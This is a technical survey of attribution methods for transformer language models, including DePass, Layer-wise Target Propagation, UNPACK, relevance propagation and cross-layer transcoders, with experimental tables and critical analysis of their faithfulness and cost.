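The readout works with any direction in the activation space. Hong and colleagues used this to find the words in a prompt that mislead a model. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish truthful from untruthful prompts using the last token's activation. The classifier's weights form a direction, and the dot product of each stream with this direction measures how much that stream's input token contributes to the "untruthful" signal.

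An earlier method, TACS (truth-aware context selection), masks the tokens whose activations the classifiers label untruthful. But a false word also affects the activations of later tokens, so TACS may mask a harmless comma that follows the error. The DePass version starts from the same flagged activations and splits them into contributions from each input token. It then masks as many tokens as TACS does, choosing those that contributed most to the untruthful signal.

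The prompts came from two datasets. In CounterFact, the model read a false statement, such as that a Korean person's mother tongue is French, and then completed a sentence about the same fact. For TruthfulQA, the researchers supplied an incorrect statement and asked the model to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Dataset | No statement | False statement | With TACS | With DePass |
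|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | CounterFact | 57.52 | 10.16 | 25.68 | 43.13 |
| | TruthfulQA | 66.10 | 33.05 | 43.57 | 46.51 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | CounterFact | 60.68 | 4.88 | 13.06 | 34.90 |
| | TruthfulQA | 73.56 | 38.92 | 49.33 | 53.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CounterFact | 60.63 | 3.30 | 16.03 | 59.16 |
| | TruthfulQA | 83.60 | 70.26 | 71.48 | 76.62 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | CounterFact | 72.20 | 9.51 | 33.29 | 55.62 |
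| | TruthfulQA | 89.96 | 65.61 | 74.54 | 76.87 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | CounterFact | 44.04 | 3.51 | 17.75 | 43.32 |
| | TruthfulQA | 71.24 | 46.14 | 60.10 | 51.90 |
| Qwen2-7B | CounterFact | 39.43 | 6.54 | 23.91 | 29.68 |
| | TruthfulQA | 77.23 | 47.25 | 68.42 | 64.87 |

On CounterFact, DePass outperformed TACS with all six models. With Llama-3.1-8B, it undid nearly all the damage from the false statement. Hong and colleagues write that DePass gives stronger gains than masking by the classifiers directly, but on TruthfulQA this holds only for the Llama models. TACS was ahead by about 8 points on Qwen2-1.5B and about 4 on Qwen2-7B. With DePass, Qwen2-1.5B scored 51.90%, hardly better than guessing between the two answers.

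DePass's advantage was smaller on TruthfulQA for every model. In a CounterFact statement the error is a single name or word, so masking it removes the misinformation. A false statement from TruthfulQA may have no single word that makes it false, so splitting activations by token would help less.

Hong and colleagues also applied the readout to features from a sparse autoencoder. In one text, a feature for climate change had an activation of 7.47 on the word "environmental", 21 tokens after "climate". DePass assigned 9.44 to "climate", −0.66 to "environmental" itself, and the remainder to other tokens. This split is surprising, since one would expect "environmental" to activate such a feature by itself. Removing "climate" from the text and running the model again would test the attribution.

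### Heads and neurons

To split by attention head, DePass starts at the layer that contains the heads. It treats each head's output as a stream and everything already in the residual stream as one more, so a layer with 32 heads gives 33 streams. Splitting an MLP layer by neuron works the same way, so one layer of Llama-2-7B, with 11,008 neurons, gives 11,009 streams. DePass then carries all the streams through the remaining layers. A head's final score therefore includes what later layers compute from its output, which the plain block sum leaves out, as well as what the head writes directly to the output.

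Hong and colleagues tested these scores on indirect object identification and CounterFact, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. They set the highest-ranked heads or neurons to zero and measured accuracy, then did the same with the lowest-ranked ones. They compared DePass's ranking with rankings by activation size and by attribution patching. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy fell more with DePass's ranking than with the others when they removed the top components, and less when they removed the bottom ones.

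This is better evidence than an exact sum would be, because the method's construction does not guarantee that its ranking will match the effects of removing heads. However, the test does not compare the size of any head's score with the size of its effect.

### Language and meaning

For the third kind of split, Hong and colleagues divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into two streams at layer 15. They trained a classifier to recognise a prompt's language from its activations, using translations of the same facts. If $P$ is the projection onto the directions in the classifier's weights, then

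$$h_i = P h_i + (I - P) h_i$$

One method splits an activation into two parts, called the language subspace and the semantic subspace. It carries both through the remaining layers and multiplies each final stream by the unembedding matrix.

The model was prompted for the native language of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes, a Dutch mathematician. For the English, French and German versions of the prompt, the top token from the semantic stream was "Dutch". The language stream gave common words and word pieces from the prompt's language, such as "the" and "an" in English, "de" in French, and "nicht" and "keine" in German.

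The result was less consistent with Qwen2-7B and a question about the city where Charles Alfred Pillsbury died. The semantic stream's top tokens included "Minneapolis" for French, German and Spanish, but not for English, where they were "order", "aug", "which" and "Charles".

"Semantic subspace" is also a strong name for everything outside the language directions. A classifier for a handful of languages supplies at most a handful of directions in a 4,096-dimensional activation, so removing a few random directions would probably leave the facts in the larger part too. A comparison with random subspaces of the same size would show how much the choice of directions matters.

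The softmax rule also affects this experiment. If the language stream contributes 0 to a neuron and the other stream contributes 1, the language stream still gets 27% of the neuron's output. Some of the language stream's content at the last layer may therefore come from neurons that do not respond to the language directions.

### Memory and time

DePass needs $M$ times as much memory for its activations as an ordinary run. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers per activation, so a 1,000-token prompt produces about 4 million numbers at each layer. With one stream per token, $M$ is 1,000 and the total rises to 4.1 billion numbers, or about 8 gigabytes at two bytes each. The MLP step can take even more memory, because it computes a score for every combination of token, stream and neuron. In this example there are 11 billion scores, which take 22 gigabytes if the program holds them all at once.

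Computation time also grows with the number of streams. Hong and colleagues describe the method as a single forward pass, but each of the $M$ streams has to go through the value, output and MLP matrices separately. This takes roughly $M$ times as much work as an ordinary run, so the work is proportional to $N^2$ when each of the $N$ tokens has a stream. Mixing the streams between positions takes on the order of $N^2 M$ operations per layer, multiplied by the vector length, and $N^2 M$ becomes $N^3$ for token streams. With one stream per token, doubling the prompt length multiplies the matrix work by four and the mixing work by eight.

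Modern hardware handles such large batches efficiently, so DePass is still much faster than removing components one by one (ablation). Scoring all 11,008 neurons in a middle layer of Llama-2-7B took 7.22 seconds with DePass and 321 seconds with ablation. The times were 2.91 and 235 seconds on Llama-3.2-3B, and 2.23 and 135 seconds on Llama-3.2-1B. The speed-ups range from 44 to 81 times, somewhat below the paper's upper figure of "two orders of magnitude".

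Hong and colleagues acknowledge that limited memory can force a user to process components in groups, one group at a time. With the ratio rule this would be harmless, because a stream's share doesn't depend on how the rest is divided. With softmax sharing, each stream's share depends on all the others through the denominator, so a program can process streams in batches only if it first sums the denominators over all of them. If it merges everything outside the current batch into one stream, the scores change, as they did when Hong and colleagues merged the pieces of the surname "Darrieux".

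### "Lossless" and "faithful"

Hong and colleagues call their decomposition "lossless", which is correct in that the streams add up to the original activation. They also claim to give each component's "exact contribution", which is a stronger claim than the mathematics supports. In the three-token example, token 2's share of the same logit was 0.02 or −0.27 depending on the rule, although both splits were lossless.

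The paper bases its claim of faithfulness partly on freezing, which it says "eliminates second-order effects". Freezing removes these effects from the calculation, but they still occur in the model. The main consequence, as Hong and colleagues state, is that DePass tracks what attention heads copy but does not explain why they attend where they do. In indirect object identification, for example, DePass does not attribute to the second "John" its role in leading later heads to attend away from that name. Hong and colleagues leave splitting queries and keys to future work.

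Deletion tests are the other basis for calling the method faithful. They provide evidence about the ranking of tokens, heads and neurons, but their results can depend on the model, the text and how the deletion is done.

### An outside test

*Layer-wise Target Propagation*, from March 2026, compared DePass with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The developers of LTP, a competing method, ran the comparison. Unlike Hong and colleagues' test, which used another model, it replaces the embeddings of deleted tokens with zeros instead of building a new prompt. It also deletes tokens only from the supporting paragraph or the review on the two datasets with longer texts.

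The table gives the probability of the correct token when only the top-ranked tokens remain, minus its probability after those tokens are deleted. This difference is averaged over different numbers of tokens, and higher is better. The datasets are Known_1000, SQuAD (questions about a paragraph) and IMDb (sentiment of film reviews).

| Method | Known_1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
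| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

On Known_1000, DePass again did better than integrated gradients but worse than the simple average of attention weights (mean attention). Mean attention did better even at deleting the top tokens, where Hong and colleagues had found DePass clearly ahead of the attention methods. The remaining probability (lower is better) was 9.17% with DePass's ranking and 6.57% with mean attention.

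On IMDb, DePass did worse than a random order. Keeping its top tokens gave the correct answer a probability of 69.65%, compared with 85.93% for keeping random tokens. Deleting its top tokens was no more effective than deleting random ones: the correct answer's probability was 85.49% and 84.44%, respectively.

Softmax sharing is one possible cause. Film reviews are much longer than the prompts in Known_1000, so streams that contribute almost nothing to a neuron could take up more of its output, and the ranking would depend less on what each word contributed. To test this, one could run DePass on IMDb with the ratio rule in place of the softmax, changing nothing else. Zeroed embeddings are another possible cause, because they give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. However, the other methods were tested on the same inputs, and most did better than chance.

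## Tracing contributions backward from the prediction

DePass carries every stream forward to the output, so the computation it needs grows with the number of streams. Many other methods start at the predicted token and work backward. When each stream's share is a linear function of that stream, both directions give identical scores, but working backward takes far less computation.

### One backward pass for all streams

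Suppose freezing has turned everything between some layer and the output into a single matrix $A$. A stream $x_m$ at that layer (its vectors at all positions, joined end to end) arrives at the output as $Ax_m$. If $w$ is the readout vector for a logit, the stream's share of that logit is

$$w^{\top}(A\,x_m) = (A^{\top}w)^{\top}x_m$$

Computing the left side requires multiplying every stream by $A$. On the right, $A^{\top}w$ is the same for all streams, so we can compute it once and take its dot product with each stream.

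We can check this on the three-token prompt from the DePass example, using the ratio rule for the neuron. The readout vector is $(1,1)$, and the final normalisation divides it by 7.52, giving $(0.133, 0.133)$. The MLP adds each stream's first coordinate to its second, so the backward step adds the weight on the second coordinate to the weight on the first, which makes the vector $(0.266, 0.133)$. The attention step then multiplies this vector by 2 for positions 1 and 2 and by 1.67 for position 3, which also has a direct route through the residual stream.

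| Position | Backward vector | Embedding | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.532, 0.266) | (2, 2) | 1.60 |
| 2 | (0.532, 0.266) | (−1, 1) | −0.27 |
| 3 | (0.443, 0.222) | (3, −3) | 0.67 |

These are the scores that the ratio rule gave going forward, but the backward pass needed only one vector per position instead of three.

One backward pass gives the contributions of any number of streams to a single readout. For example, it can show which words raise "Paris" above "known" if $w$ is the difference between the two tokens' readout vectors. A forward pass carries a fixed set of streams, whose contributions can then be calculated for any number of readouts. This may take less computation when scoring the same streams against thousands of candidate tokens.

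The equality fails for DePass's softmax sharing, which gives part of a neuron's output even to a stream that contributes nothing. A linear map always sends zero to zero, so no backward vector can reproduce DePass's scores. The equality also fails for the Shapley average, because splitting a stream changes its total share. DecompX's AbsDot rule for biases uses absolute values, so DecompX can run backward only if it leaves out the biases or keeps them as a separate term.

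Standard gradient software can do the backward pass. Arras and colleagues replace each nonlinear step with one that has the same output but treats the frozen factor as a constant. For example, a program can compute GELU as its input times a recorded ratio. The gradient of this altered network is $A^{\top}w$. Their version of AttnLRP ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an existing toolbox that applies the rules layer by layer.

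The gradient of the unaltered network gives different scores, mainly because of normalisation. Doubling the last activation doesn't change its normalised version, so the logit stays the same. The dot product of this gradient with the activation is therefore zero, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the divisor. Gradient×Input scores each part of the last activation by multiplying it by this gradient, so the scores would sum to zero however large the logit is, whereas they sum to the logit when the divisor is frozen.

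### Direct logit attribution

The shortest backward pass stops at the last activation and multiplies each block's output by the readout vector, as the background section did with the block sum. Researchers call this direct logit attribution.

This method counts only what a block writes directly to the output. If a head in layer 2 writes a vector that an MLP in layer 20 turns into the answer, the method credits the MLP. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* notes that this makes the scores less informative for early layers. *Logit Prisms* (Nguyễn, 2024) extends the method by treating nonlinear activations as constants, and uses it to split gemma-2b's logits within the attention and MLP layers as well.

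The choice of readout vector matters because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. GPT-2's raw logits are often around −100. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) used AttnLRP to explain the raw logit, and the scores had a negative total on 99.5% of the examples and ranked tokens far worse than chance. The paper instead subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary or uses the difference between two candidate tokens' logits.

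### Blocks taken or skipped

A frozen residual block turns $x$ into $x + Bx$, or $(I+B)x$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Two blocks in a row give

$$(I+B_2)(I+B_1) = I + B_1 + B_2 + B_2B_1$$

Each of the four terms is a path that skips both blocks, enters only the first, enters only the second, or enters both. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so $L$ blocks give $2^L$ paths. GPT-2 Medium has 48 attention and MLP blocks, so it has about 281 trillion paths. Its block sum has 49 terms because the sum groups paths by the last block they enter.

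Elhage and colleagues used this expansion to read small attention-only models directly from their weights. In a one-layer model, the path that skips attention depends only on the current token, so it can learn pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". The path through an attention head adds the effect of an earlier token on the prediction of the next token.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, had counted the same $2^n$ paths in image networks, but without freezing anything. For two blocks, their expansion is

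$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

The last term doesn't split in two unless $f_2$ is linear. The $2^n$ paths are therefore routes through a diagram of the network, and they become summable vectors only after freezing. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes Jet Expansions, a more recent framework that also writes a residual network's computation as a sum over paths.

Veit and colleagues tested how much the paths depend on one another by deleting blocks from a trained 54-block network. Deleting one block removed half the paths but hardly changed the error, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. In a network without residual connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. With ten blocks deleted, about a thousandth of the paths remained (the paper says a millionth), and the error was around 0.2. But deleting $f_1$ changes the input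 to $f_2$, so the experiment also altered the surviving paths.

A backward pass adds up all the paths without listing them. At each block, it computes the vector that goes through the block, adds it to the vector that skips the block, and continues with the sum, so the pass takes 48 steps in GPT-2 Medium. Finding the paths that contributed most requires a separate search, and in a deep model that search has to discard weak paths early.

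### Relevance propagation and ALTI-Logit

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes scores backward instead of vectors. If a linear layer computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij}$ and output $j$ has the score $R_j$, input $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

with a small constant added to the denominator in practice. Write each score as the activation times some weight, $R_j = z_j t_j$. Then $z_j$ cancels, leaving $R_i = z_i \sum_j w_{ij} t_j$, which is the input's activation times a weight that the transposed matrix has carried backward. For activation functions, LRP uses the ratio rule. With attention weights and normalisation divisors frozen as well, LRP gives the same scores as the pass with $A^{\top}w$.

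Biases absorb part of the score at each layer, so the input scores add up to the logit only in a model without biases. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero to check an implementation.

AttnLRP can also credit a token that only steered a head's attention, but its scores don't add up to the logit.

ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2023, begins with direct logit attribution. It divides each attention block's share among the positions that the block drew on, with the attention weights frozen. It then traces those positions back to input tokens by multiplying tables of mixing fractions, as ALTI does. It does not divide the MLPs' shares any further, so

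$$\sum_t R_t + \sum_{\ell} R_{\text{MLP}}^{\ell} = \text{logit}$$

where $R_t$ is the score of token $t$. If an MLP at the last position turns "France" into "Paris", its direct contribution stays with the MLP and "France" gets none of it. The tables also hide cancellation between routes, for the reasons given earlier for rollout.

### A test on subjects and verbs

Arras and colleagues compared these methods on the verb-agreement sentences described earlier, using the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. "LRP" is the version with frozen attention weights, and "gradient" ranks tokens by the size of the true gradient.

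| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Gradient | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient×Input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

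On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit did best even though it leaves the MLPs undivided and multiplies contribution tables. On Llama, AttnLRP was ahead by at least 14 points. In the Llama-3.2-1B examples from Arras and colleagues, ALTI-Logit gives high scores to both the start-of-text token and the subject. The start-of-text token would take one of the top two places, which may account for part of the gap.

The ranking also depends on what the test counts as correct. One of the four measures required the subject to have a positive score and every other token a score of zero or below. On this measure, the three decomposition methods got between 23% and 45% of tokens right, compared with 50% for random scores. Arras and colleagues conclude that the requirement is wrong, since other words can also support the correct verb. They also found that an earlier benchmark treated the first subject in each sentence as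 the answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small (1 means the subject always ranks first) was about 0.60 on that benchmark and 0.81 on theirs.

### UNPACK: credit for lookups and writers

Chen and colleagues designed UNPACK to recover the routes through a model as well as the scores of its input tokens. It treats attention heads and MLPs as lookups. Each has a list of entries, and its output is a weighted sum of their values:

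$$\text{output} = \sum_i \phi_i\, U_i$$

In an attention head, the entries are the earlier positions, $\phi_i$ is the attention weight, and $U_i$ is the value vector. In an MLP, the entries are neurons, $\phi_i$ is a neuron's activation, and $U_i$ is its fixed output vector.

UNPACK starts with direct logit attribution, which gives every head and MLP some credit $I$. It divides this credit among the entries according to how much each contributed in a direction $d$:

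$$I_i = I\,\frac{\phi_i\,(U_i\cdot d)}{\sum_k \phi_k\,(U_k\cdot d)}$$

At the output, $d$ is the readout vector. Further down, it is the vector that the block actually wrote.

The next step divides each entry's credit among the earlier components that wrote to the residual stream at the relevant position. For a neuron, UNPACK applies the ratio rule again, dividing the credit in proportion to each component's contribution to the neuron's input. For a head, it splits the credit equally among three branches, which go to the components that wrote the key at the attended position, the query at the current position, and the value. UNPACK repeats both steps until all the credit reaches the embeddings, and it sets a floor on denominators whose terms nearly cancel.

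In the background section's example, a head had weights of 0.75 on position 5 and 0.25 on position 6, with values of $(4,0)$ and $(0,8)$. If the readout vector is $(1,1)$, the head's credit is 5, with 3 going to position 5 and 2 to position 6. Each branch at position 5 then receives 1. If an earlier head supplied three quarters of the query-key score through the key, it receives 0.75 from the key branch.

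Multiplying by the value changes how much credit goes to the start-of-text token, which many heads attend to even though its value adds almost nothing. This token ranked first on 32% of name-completion prompts when Chen and colleagues divided credit by attention weight alone, but never ranked first under UNPACK's rule.

Chen and colleagues argue that UNPACK's scores follow from two assumptions about transformers, the lookup form and the additive residual stream, but those assumptions also allow other ways of dividing credit. Suppose the value at some position is $(3,1)$, one component wrote $(3,0)$, another wrote $(0,1)$, and the logit depends only on the second coordinate. The frozen backward pass gives all the credit to the second component, but UNPACK's value branch gives 90% of it to the first, because it divides credit by each component's share of the value's squared length, regardless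 of the readout.

The key and query branches have a similar weakness. They can assign credit to a component that adds 5 to a head's score at every position, even though this leaves the attention weights unchanged.

### How well UNPACK's scores hold up

The first test concerned interaction scores, which measure how strongly one component affects the lookups of a later one. For attention, the score is the standard deviation, across positions, of the component's effect on the query-key scores. It is unaffected by a constant added at every position, as it should be. For an MLP, the score is the length of the component's contribution to the neurons' inputs.

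Chen and colleagues summed each component's scores over all later heads, or over all later MLPs. They then subtracted the component's vector from the inputs of those heads or MLPs and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. The table gives the rank correlation between the summed score and this loss in prediction quality, computed within each layer and averaged across layers.

| Model | Components tested | Attention | MLP |
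|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

These correlations are high, but Chen and colleagues used only about five components per layer, chosen to cover the range of scores. Widely spaced scores are easier to rank correctly than those of a random sample. Comparing the interaction score with the length of each component's vector would show how much the score adds. The correlations also don't test how UNPACK divides credit, because it computes the interaction scores before the backward pass begins.

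The second test concerns the backward pass and uses GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, where Wang and colleagues had identified three connections and the branch (query, key or value) that each uses. Chen and colleagues started UNPACK at the receiving heads on 100 prompts and ranked the earlier heads by credit. The S-inhibition heads ranked first among the inputs to the name movers' queries and appeared in every case. Among the inputs to the name movers' keys, the S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 10 and appeared in only 48% of cases. The duplicate token and induction heads had median ranks of 1 and 2 for the S-inhibition heads' values, and the previous token heads ranked third for the induction heads' keys.

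CD-T and DePass don't count a head's effect on another head's attention, so the query result is a gain over both. The rankings exclude layer 0 heads, which would otherwise take many of the top places.

The results were more mixed for the circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Without layer 0, at least one member of each expected group of inputs ranked in the top four. But of the six heads that should feed the MLP in layer 8, one ranked 2nd and another 31st.

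The third test was a deletion test on 300 sentences, again with GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues set token embeddings to zero one at a time, once starting with the least relevant token and once starting with the most relevant, and measured the area between the two probability curves.

| Method | Area (higher is better) | Sentences with a positive area |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
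| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| LRP with frozen attention | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random order | −0.001 | 49% |

Information Flow Routes, which traces the size of contributions backward, gives a token the same score whichever prediction is being explained. It still came within 0.001 of UNPACK, so this test mostly measures whether a method finds tokens that matter to the model in general. The result may not transfer to other models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* tested Information Flow Routes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that it did worse than a random order on two of three datasets.

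UNPACK's signed scores contain information that this kind of deletion test doesn't measure. In a name-completion prompt where "John" appears twice, the first "John" received 22.2% of the positive credit for predicting "John" again, and the second received 7.3%. In control prompts with three different names, the name in the second "John"'s place received 23.9% for predicting itself and 8.7% for predicting an unrelated name. The second "John" gave the prediction "John" no more support than an unrelated name in that place would. This fits with the circuit suppressing the repeated name.

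### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) carries the readout vector backward and takes its dot product with any head, neuron or embedding. Its equations use the transpose of each matrix, as in $A^{\top}w$, although the LTP paper describes this as inverting the network. In a gated MLP, half the vector goes through the gate and half through the signal that the gate multiplies. In an attention head, half goes through the value and a quarter each through the query and key.

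The best choice of those fractions depended on what the developers were scoring. Results for input tokens were best when 50 to 70% went through values and signals, and results for heads and neurons were best at about 20%. The developers use 50% throughout. LRP with frozen attention sends everything through the value, and UNPACK sends a third through it.

LTP is much faster than DePass on long prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scoring the SQuAD questions took 129 seconds with LTP and 5,452 seconds with DePass. On the short prompts of Known_1000, LTP took 5 seconds and DePass took 15.

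LTP uses AttnLRP's softmax rule, so its scores don't add up to the logit. The loss is about 2.3% per layer, which its developers describe as small. But if each loss is a fraction of the original logit, the total loss over 32 layers is 74%. That would fit the normalised gap of 0.73 they measured between the summed input scores and the logit. For Gradient×Input the gap was 1.01, which is expected if its scores sum to roughly zero.

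LTP's ranking can still be useful despite this gap. On name completion, its scores for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correlated at 0.80 with the effects of patching each head's activation. In tests that instead removed and restored components, LTP's ranking did best on Known_1000, but on name completion, simply ranking heads by the size of their activation did better (92.9 against 86.9, where higher is better).

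### IG-Lens: probability by layer

Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, divides a different quantity, the probability of the predicted token, and divides it among layers. Let $p(h)$ be the probability that the token would have if the final normalisation, unembedding and softmax were applied directly to an activation $h$. The share of layer $\ell$ is

$$p(h^{\ell}) - p(h^{\ell-1})$$

When the layers' shares are added up, every intermediate term cancels, leaving the final probability minus the probability computed from a baseline activation. The method's name refers to integrated gradients, but the default version computes no gradients, because the integral along a straight line between two activations equals the difference between their probabilities. Each layer's share is therefore the change from one layer to the next in the output of the logit lens, an older tool that applies the final readout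 to every layer.

Softmax is nonlinear, so equal contributions to a logit can have unequal effects on the probability. With two candidate tokens, raising the logit difference from −4 to −2 increases the probability from 2% to 12%, while raising it from −1 to 1 increases the probability from 27% to 73%. IG-Lens assigns much more attribution to the second increase, while direct logit attribution scores both equally.

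Nguyen asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for the capital of Vietnam. In the answer, the last layer supplied 0.59 of the probability of "anoi", the second piece of "Hanoi". For the word "capital", layer 12 received a share of 0.96, but the analysis started there, so its share includes everything below it.

The split does not label contributions by input token, so it cannot show whether "Vietnam" or "capital" produced the rise at a given layer. It also leaves out what a layer contributes through the blocks above it. If layer 5 writes something that only layer 15 makes readable, the split attributes the effect to layer 15. Nguyen proposes ablating the layers with the largest shares to see whether this lowers the probability most, but has not yet run that test.

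## Learned components and the remainder they leave

A network's heads and neurons are ready-made components, but they are often hard to interpret. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the same head can play different roles in different texts. For example, if a neuron responds to both legal citations and Korean names, and a backward pass assigns it 0.4 of a logit, the score doesn't show which of the two mattered.

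Researchers therefore often use the features of a learned dictionary as labels instead. Explaining a model's behaviour can also take fewer of these features than neurons. Shi and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues explained most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on subject-verb agreement with about 100 sparse autoencoder features, but needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

### Transcoders

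A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation as a labelled sum at one point in the network, but it doesn't describe the computation between points. Suppose an MLP block turns "France" and "capital" into "Paris". One autoencoder may find features for "France" and "capital" in the block's input, and another may find a feature for "Paris" in its output. To connect the input features to the output feature, we would still have to go through the block's neurons using an allocation rule or a gradient.

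A transcoder takes in the block's input $x$ and learns to reproduce its output $y$:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $f$ is a ReLU or a similar function, and most of the activations $z_i$ are zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which the feature adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer for the Qwen-3 language models.

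Training minimises the squared distance between $\hat y$ and $y$, usually with a penalty for active features. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead kept only the 1,024 largest activations in each layer of their image models, so they needed no penalty.

DePass and similar methods divide a neuron's output among the streams that entered it. With a transcoder, each active feature starts a new stream under its own label, so there is no nonlinear output to divide. Finding which earlier streams activated the feature requires a separate analysis.

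Ding and colleagues prefer transcoders for tracing circuits because a transcoder can replace the block's computation on any input, while the relations between autoencoder features usually depend on the input. But a transcoder is trained only to match the block's output, so even a transcoder with no error on its training data could produce that output by a different mechanism and fail on unfamiliar text.

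### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a way of studying models from the AI company Anthropic with transcoders whose features can write to several layers. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features there have activations

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big)$$

JumpReLU keeps a number above a threshold and replaces anything lower with zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ uses the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

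$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A layer 3 feature therefore has one decoder vector for layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on. Ameisen and colleagues train all layers together on the total squared error plus the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert d_i^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $d_i^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The tanh levels off at 1, so the sum roughly counts the active features.

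The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. If these errors are ratios of squared lengths, as is usual, the error vector is typically about a third as long as the MLP output in the first model and almost half as long in the second.

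Cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to many layers, shorten the chains a researcher must follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version replaced them with features in layer 1. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

This convenience can lead to attributing outputs to the wrong layer. The later MLPs computed their outputs from their own inputs, but the cross-layer sum attributes part of those outputs to a feature in layer 1. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph leaves out. If the model also works that way, the shorter explanation is wrong about the mechanism.

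### Building the local replacement model

One can replace the MLPs with their reconstructions and run the resulting model. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which adds a correction:

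1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation divisors.
2. Replace every MLP with its transcoder reconstruction.
3. For each token $i$ and layer $\ell$, add the error term $e_i^{\ell} = y_i^{\ell} - \hat y_i^{\ell}$ as a fixed vector.
4. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their recorded values.

Suppose the true MLP output at one token is $(3,2)$. Two transcoder features are active: the first has activation 2 and decoder vector $(1,0)$, and the second has activation 1 and decoder vector $(0.5,1.5)$. Ignoring the decoder bias, their sum is $(2.5,1.5)$, so the error term is $(0.5,0.5)$:

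$$2\,(1,0) + 1\,(0.5,1.5) + (0.5,0.5) = (3,2)$$

The first layer's output is now exact, so the second layer receives the same input as in the original model. Its features have the same activations, and adding its error term makes its output exact too. Repeating this through every layer gives exactly the original logits. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the construction to image generators, including FLUX.1.

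The match holds no matter how bad the transcoder is. If every feature were inactive, the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs, apart from biases, and the decomposition would reduce to the block sum from the background section.

The match also holds only for the recorded input. Suppose that on another prompt the true output is $(1,4)$ and the features give $(1.2,3)$. The correct error term is then $(-0.2,1)$. Reusing the error term from the recorded input would give $(1.7,3.5)$ instead of the true output.

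### The weight of an edge

Ameisen and colleagues draw the result as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the most likely output logits. Each edge gives one node's direct contribution to another.

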